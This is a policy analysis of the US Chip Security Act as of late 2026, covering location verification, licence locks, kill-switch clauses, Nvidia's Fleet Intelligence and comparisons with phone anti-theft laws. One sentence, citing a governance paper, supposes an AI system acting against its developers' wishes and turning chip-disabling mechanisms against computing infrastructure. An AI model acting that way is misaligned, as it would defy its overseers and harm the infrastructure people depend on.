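The department could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. An American cloud company might only have to certify the chips in its own data centres, while a little-known reseller in a country with frequent smuggling might have to use signal checks. This flexibility also accommodates some secure data centres that have no internet connection and can't answer a ping.

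The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the bill's mechanisms could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Some descriptions of the bill are less accurate because they leave out the alternatives to location tracking. For example, Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House select committee on China said the March bill would require the Commerce Department to implement location verification. The budget office expected the extra work to occupy ten full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people couldn't inspect many foreign data centres, so the scheme would depend heavily on companies checking themselves or on automatic reports.

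Audits are also easier to cheat. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal experience, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. A company that knows when inspectors are coming could bring chips back for the day or set up dummy servers. An inspector could detect the dummies by checking for a signature from each chip, but would also need a list of the chips' identities to detect any borrowed for the visit.

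The deadlines became longer as the bill advanced. Rehman compares the March version with the original, and Huizenga's June text made further changes:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism required on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, but the reporting duty is optional |
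| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms found appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman thinks these periods are far too long, given how quickly AI is developing. They are maximums, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. But the June text requires it to consult the public, report its plans to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270, which leaves only about three months to turn the proposal into a final rule.

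The June version weakened the main requirement in a less obvious way. The March version required chips to have a mechanism that could reliably detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires this only as far as is consistent with the department's own recommendations. The department could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

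The June text applies to chips designed or marketed for data centres, and only when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt. A chip already abroad that stays with the same owner would apparently not need a mechanism either, although the department could still check its location and keep a record of its user.

### The clause on kill switches

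Huizenga's amendment states that it should not be read as directing the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The amendment also does not direct the department to require location verification that needs physical hardware changes, or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

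The bill's kill-switch wording prevents anyone from citing this law as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which quotes the wording from an earlier version, overstates its effect by saying the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". Nvidia could add a kill switch voluntarily, and another clause leaves the department's enforcement powers under existing export law unchanged. Whether those powers would allow the department to demand remote disabling as a condition of an export licence is a separate legal question.

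The clause also limits what the department could do with the later assessments. The department would have to study methods for preventing unauthorized use of chips, and a licence lock is an obvious one. It could recommend one to Congress, but if it tried to require one under this law, a chip company would have a strong argument that Congress had not authorized it. The Act in this form therefore provides for location checks and audits, but Foster needs a separate bill for his boot lock.

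### China's summons over the H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

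Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and rejected the comparison with phone locks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia had commercial reasons to be emphatic, because Chinese customers who feared a remote shutdown could buy Chinese chips instead.

The summons was an accusation and doesn't prove that the H20 had any such function. China also has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. Still, this happened when the Chip Security Act was only a bill. Foreign buyers may decide whether to trust a chip before reading a clause on kill switches, and they may reasonably ask what a later software update could add.

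The campaign group answers that location software would be transparent, controlled by the owner and separate from the chip's computing work. It also says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit government surveillance, but Huizenga's June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information.

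### Whether tracking is feasible

Infobae reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Trade associations had also argued that companies should first validate the technology on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that nobody can validate the technology on that scale without deploying it. The fund says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

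Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, they essentially said that of course they could do it. He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His story is plausible, given the statement that campaigners quote, but he is a sponsor of the bill and there is no record of the conversation.

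The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Measuring the delay to a cooperative customer's chip is fairly easy. It is harder to build a system that works in thousands of data centres, gives few false alarms and withstands owners who are trying to defeat it. The prototypes and Nvidia's reported private view suggest that the basic method works, but neither shows that it would withstand determined smugglers. Cost looks like a weaker objection. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the Act's options.

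### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers could use it to track their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. In May 2026, the company also promoted its ability to verify the integrity of chips through cryptography.

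On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia now described the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

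Fleet Intelligence is a form of location verification, and the announcement does not give Nvidia a way to disable a chip. The industry's doubts about feasibility are harder to maintain now that Nvidia is requiring of some customers what its trade association called unworkable. But a smuggler might not buy chips as a neocloud, and a customer who installs the tool might later disconnect it. Nvidia would then discover the problem only if it investigated missing reports. Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate, so it may also have been trying to influence the legislation.

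Some honest sellers have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US licensing rules for the region were a hurdle for properly screened customers. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get approval.

### The Act's status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act gained support in November 2026 after reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says American officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's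 board reinstated him 11 days later.

Supporters had already found a way to avoid a separate vote on the Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that senators would add the Act and two other bills on China's access to chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. All three were in the Senate's version by November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find it hard to veto the defence bill because he wants the spending in it.

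On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the three measures in the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported this for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the private negotiations, who said the measures had changed little. She describes the Chip Security Act as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so companies could apparently still use inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

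The Act was not law at that point. Negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. If the June deadlines stayed in the final text and the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

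## Whether the phone precedent carries over to AI chips

Supporters of chip controls sometimes point out that phones already have similar functions. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, advocates of location verification answer their critics by citing iPhones, which can even be disabled remotely after a theft. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

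1. Minnesota and California required anti-theft functions on phones, and people accepted the laws.
2. Certain features of phone locks explain this. The locks protect owners, owners can turn them off, they cost little, and companies already sold them.
3. Controls on AI chips would share those features.
4. People could therefore accept chip controls too.

The first premise is true in the weak sense that nobody campaigned for repeal. The second is plausible, but the two states had all these features at once, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and whether it holds depends on whether the control is an owner-controlled lock, location verification or a licence lock. The argument also concerns only acceptance, and a control that everyone accepted could still fail to stop smuggling.

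### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered the comparison with phones in August 2025, days after China's regulator raised concerns about the H20 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*). David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the reply, which Nvidia published in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*), so he was addressing Chinese customers as well as American lawmakers.

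In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber rejects "find my phone" and "remote wipe" as models for a chip kill switch because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." He calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

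California requires manufacturers to include a lock on phones but lets users decide whether to use it. A chip law on the same model would require Nvidia to include a lock and give its customers the same choice. Reber's objection to switches beyond the user's control wouldn't apply to that law, but the law would do nothing to stop smuggling, because smugglers would leave the lock off.

Reber's two examples also favor his argument because both depend on the owner doing something after losing the phone. Activation Lock, by contrast, usually turns on by default, and Apple runs the servers that enforce it. Apple could therefore refuse to activate a customer's phone, which already puts it in roughly the position of Reber's car dealer. People buy iPhones anyway, presumably because they expect Apple to use this power only against thieves.

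The contrast between software and hardware is weaker. California lets phone manufacturers use either. For chips, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal on AI and national security, suggests adding controls through firmware updates, without redesigning the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence lock to run in firmware. Reber is therefore wrong that a chip control must be hardwired. But if the chip's holder can replace the firmware, a smuggler can remove the lock. To prevent that, designers would have to keep the holder from changing the lock, which would put it beyond the user's control, as Reber says, whether it was in firmware or hardware.

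A chip control need not be secret either. With Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, the customer installs a small program on its servers. The program collects measurements of each chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a certificate it holds, and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change a customer's settings, and it publishes the code so that customers can check. The pass-or-fail check works only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

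The same tool can estimate a chip's location from signal delay. The estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which relays a Reuters report.

### Single points of failure and the Clipper Chip

Reber also objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, and publishing the code wouldn't answer that objection. Anyone who took over a licence issuer's system could stop every chip that depended on it. Researchers interested in such controls accept this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers letting regulators disable chips remotely, but warns that attackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could turn the mechanism against computing infrastructure. It concludes that remote enforcement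 may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases.

Phone locks also have central points of failure, but a failure there would do less damage than one in AI chip licensing. If Apple's activation servers went down, phones already in use would keep working, whereas a data centre that couldn't renew its chip licences would stop once the current ones ran out.

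Reber also lists places that use Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The Chip Security Act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, so a shutdown under current proposals would be less dangerous than the list suggests, but some hospitals and public services rely on data centres. California addressed a similar problem by excluding emergency calls from the functions a phone lock had to disable. A licence lock could exempt some customers in advance, but it is hard to distinguish a hospital's work from anyone else's at the chip level.

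Reber cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. Security researchers found flaws in the system, and the government abandoned it after a backlash. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location verification needs no new hardware and can't read what a chip is computing. It also quotes Reber's phrase about software "controlled by the user" to support its own proposal.

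That reply works for location verification, although "controlled by the user" overstates the user's control if they must run the software to keep buying chips. It works less well for a licence lock, which, like the Clipper Chip, would give whoever held a central secret some power over every device, even though it wouldn't read anyone's data.

### Phones and the three chip designs compared

The table compares the phone lock that California requires with the three designs for chips. The entries for chip locks are predictions, because nobody has deployed such locks widely.

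| | Phone lock | Owner-controlled chip lock | Location verification | Licence lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the command | In practice, the owner | The company that owns the chip | Nobody; a server only asks for a reply | No command needed; the maker or a government withholds renewal |
| Whom it protects | The owner, and other owners if theft falls | The owner | The exporting country, and sellers who follow the rules | The exporting country |
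| Can the holder opt out | The owner can | The owner can | Not if a law or the seller requires it, though the Act would accept alternatives such as audits | No |
| Does the holder want to defeat it | A thief does | A thief does | A smuggler does; honest holders have little reason to | A smuggler does, and an honest holder might |
| Cost of a false trigger | One phone locked until the owner unlocks it | Chips idle until the owner unlocks them | An unnecessary investigation; chips keep working | Chips idle until the issuer renews the licence |
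| Effect on foreign buyers' trust | Little visible effect | Probably small, if the maker can't use the lock | Some loss, depending on who sees the data | Probably the largest loss |

An owner-controlled chip lock matches the phone lock in nearly every row of the table, but it is the least useful design to lawmakers because it leaves a smuggler's chips running. The licence lock could stop those chips, but it differs from the phone lock in every row. Location verification falls in between, mainly because a mistake doesn't stop the chip.

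The cost of mistakes can be large even if the checks are accurate. Suppose there are one million exported chips, and smugglers have diverted 2 percent of them. A check flags 90 percent of the diverted chips, but network faults also lead it to flag 1 percent of the others. It then flags

20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000 diverted chips and 980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800 legitimate ones.

About 35 percent of the flagged chips would be where they are supposed to be. The list would still be useful to investigators, who currently have little idea where to look. But if every flag led to a refused licence, 9,800 chips whose holders had done nothing wrong would stop working. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, their holders would lose a total of about $470,000 a day. By contrast, a phone owner who triggers the lock by mistake can usually undo it within minutes.

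### A lock that works against the holder

A phone lock enforces the owner's property rights against a thief, whereas a licence lock on an AI chip would limit what the owner can do with its property. Export controls apply to whoever holds the chip, and that holder may have paid full price for it. The holder may even have bought the chip legally, from a reseller in a country where the sale was allowed, and broken the rules only by moving it.

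An opt-out would have a different effect on chips than on phones. A phone thief usually can't tell which owners have turned the lock off, so a few unlocked phones don't make theft much more attractive. With chips, the people most likely to opt out are smugglers. An export control with California's opt-out would therefore miss the chips it was meant to control, so lawmakers can't accommodate objecting chip owners the way California accommodated phone owners.

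Some holders of AI chips already look for ways around controls. In August 2025, two people told Reuters that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, The Nation Thailand, 2025). Smugglers routinely checked shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers for trackers and sometimes removed them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Those trackers were physical devices packed with the goods, so removing one is easier than defeating a check built into the chip.

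Smugglers also have more money than phone thieves to spend on getting around a lock. The Action Fund's estimate of smuggling in 2024 implies a value of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. If a way around the lock cost $5 million to develop and worked on 10,000 chips, it would add $500 to the cost of each, or 1 to 1.4 percent of its value. Phone thieves share tools for getting around locks too, but each phone is worth far less. The evidence that phone locks hold up reasonably well is therefore a poor guide to how a chip lock would do.

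The contrast between owner and holder is less sharp in a few cases. The lock on a stolen iPhone also shuts out someone who bought it used without knowing it was stolen. A licence lock would do much the same to a company that bought a diverted server from a reseller in good faith. Employers can already lock the work phones they own, and by the same reasoning a cloud company could keep the power to disable chips it leases. That reasoning wouldn't justify a maker or a government disabling chips after they are sold.

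The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, gives a different iPhone example that fits export controls better. The iPhone's hardware keeps users from installing unauthorized applications. This restricts the owner, and Apple's customers have mostly tolerated it. But they know about the restriction when they buy, can choose another brand, and still have a phone that works. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, and a refused licence could leave them with no working chip.

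### What data-centre owners might want

Some owners already track their chips for their own benefit. Reuters reported that Alphabet's Google does so "for security purposes", though the company didn't respond to a request for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* retold this as protection against theft and other security breaches, but Reuters didn't mention theft. Google may care more about tampering, since CNAS says it uses a hardware-based method to check remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised.

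Google's location checks show that a large owner finds it worthwhile to know where its chips are. They are weak evidence of whether owners would accept tracking by someone else, because Google runs them on its own chips. Neither Reuters nor CNAS reports that Google can disable a stolen chip.

Theft protection could still give honest owners a reason to support location checks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could use location data to find stolen or missing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that owners could cheaply show that they still had their chips and were obeying export rules. An owner who can prove this might get its next shipment approved faster.

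Theft is probably a smaller worry for owners of AI chips than it was for phone users, because the chips are usually kept in guarded buildings, while people carry phones through crowded streets. None of the proposals' supporters has published a count of AI chips stolen from their owners, as opposed to chips the owners diverted. Without visible victims, a campaign for chip locks would lack the robbery stories that helped pass the phone laws.

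### Legal limits on who may use the control

California generally required a court order before a government agency could use a phone lock to cut off communications. A law on chip controls could set similar limits by listing the grounds on which an issuer may refuse to renew a licence, requiring notice to the customer, and keeping the chip running while the customer appeals. Keeping chips running during appeals would also reduce the harm from false alarms, but it would give smugglers more time to use them.

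The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches limits what officials can demand under the Act, but it sets no conditions for using a kill switch that a company built for another reason.

Written limits on remote disabling would also protect foreign customers less well than they protected Californians. A phone owner in San Francisco could vote for the legislators who wrote the rules and, since 2017, could ask a local court to restore service. A cloud company in Malaysia would depend on American law and officials. Congress could change the rules without the company's consent, much as California replaced its own rules on service shutoffs after a few years. A chip that can't be disabled gives a foreign buyer more assurance than a statute can, although a later firmware update could make disabling possible.

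### From a voluntary feature to a requirement

Nvidia's monitoring tool has moved from optional toward mandatory, much as phone locks did, but faster. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Less than a year later, it announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use the tool so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce this or what happens to a customer who refuses.

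In both cases a company had a working product before lawmakers required one, which made the requirement cheaper to meet and harder to oppose. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act followed this pattern. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* described it as light regulation that would count companies' existing security practices as acceptable mechanisms. Leno's 2014 amendments had likewise brought the California bill closer to what Apple and Microsoft already planned to sell.

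Cost shouldn't prevent the same outcome. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update for location verification might cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer, and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from selling less advanced chips to China, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even if the estimate is several times too low, lost sales would matter more to Nvidia than the cost of the system.

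The phone laws, however, put the duty on companies and left users a choice, whereas Nvidia's new rule takes a choice away from some of its customers. That makes the rule a weaker sign of acceptance. The neoclouds may comply only because they can't easily buy comparable chips elsewhere.

### Whether tracking would lead to disabling

Location verification can't switch off a chip, but Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts expect a tracking requirement to raise privacy concerns and eventually lead to more intrusive controls on the chip itself.

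They have reasons for this fear. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster proposed tracking chips and locking unlicensed ones together, and he still plans a separate bill for the lock. *Superintelligence Strategy* also combines the two, describing a chip that could disable its key functions if it detected that it had crossed an unauthorized border. Researchers sometimes present the potential for later uses as an advantage. IAPS writes that location verification could "unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues for giving policymakers options, while accepting that researchers can't yet foresee every use or know whether it would be desirable.

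The purpose of a lock could also widen. Petrie presents his licence lock first as a way to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, but adds that regulators could stop renewing licences if someone discovered dangerous AI capabilities. A customer who had obeyed every export rule could then lose the use of its chips. There may be good reasons for such a power in an emergency, but it needs a separate justification, and a buyer who accepted a lock to prevent smuggling hasn't agreed to this wider use.

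Location verification would also make a licence lock easier to build. Both need a reliable way to identify each chip, and an issuer could use location records to decide which licences to renew. If the checks showed thousands of diverted chips in China, where American inspectors can't seize them, some lawmakers would ask why the chips were still running, and political pressure for a lock could grow. The Act already directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer, according to Asianet Newsable.

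Still, tracking doesn't create the power to disable. Transformer points out that delay-based checks need no kill switch, and the program Nvidia distributes can only read data. In a statement to Reuters, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, Nvidia said that no feature of its chips lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely. Someone would have to design a licence lock, install it on chips and, if companies wouldn't do so voluntarily, get Congress to require it. Opponents could object at each step.

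The history of phones gives some support to both sides. Phone locks did expand after 2013, as companies turned them on by default and added new protections, but the owner was still normally the person who could trigger and reverse the lock. In 2026, some British peers proposed letting an undefined "relevant authority" request a block, then withdrew the proposal without a vote. So proposals to widen access do appear once a control exists, but they don't always succeed. Phones may have been easier to protect from this kind of expansion because police had other ways to reach a suspect, whereas American officials have few other ways to reach a chip in China.

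The lack of past abuse is weaker evidence about chips than about phones. Sharma's (2026) opinion column *'Kill switch'* notes that there is no widely documented case of a company like Nvidia acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. If Nvidia's denials that it can disable chips remotely are true, it couldn't have done so. The column also claims that chipmakers can shut down chips through tracking systems, but later explains that monitoring data alone can't shut down a chip and that the manufacturer has to deliberately build in that function.

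The fear that location checks will expand into remote disabling is therefore a better argument for separating the two functions than for rejecting location checks. A law that banned a disabling function would reassure critics more than the current clause, which does not require one but still allows it. Nobody has proposed such a ban, perhaps because it would also rule out the licence lock that some of the Act's supporters want.

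### What foreign buyers might accept

Phone buyers around the world accepted a lock that depends on an American company's servers. Chip buyers might be less willing because they have more at stake. Unlike most iPhone owners, a government that builds its AI services on imported chips has to consider what would happen in a dispute with Washington.

The trade associations fear that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei could become the more viable choice if foreign governments distrusted tracked chips, though Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. It added that worries about backdoors and tracking posed the same problem for Nvidia, a loss of trust among overseas customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also questions whether controls built into chips would preserve trust in American technology.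 These are forecasts, and no one has yet measured how many sales chipmakers would lose because of a location check.

Early reactions from Southeast Asia suggest that some buyers object more to losing access than to being tracked. Richard Rudometkin, the hardware seller in Malaysia who was willing to adopt Nvidia's tool, told Martin he feared the new American licensing rules would end up "vilifying an entire region". Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorized re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. His request doesn't mean he would agree to checks on every chip.

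Even if these buyers reject an open location check, their shipments may still be tracked, since American authorities have already hidden trackers in some of them. An open system with published code would at least let customers see what it reports. A licence lock would require much more trust, because customers would depend on Washington to keep renewing the licences for as long as the chips were in use.
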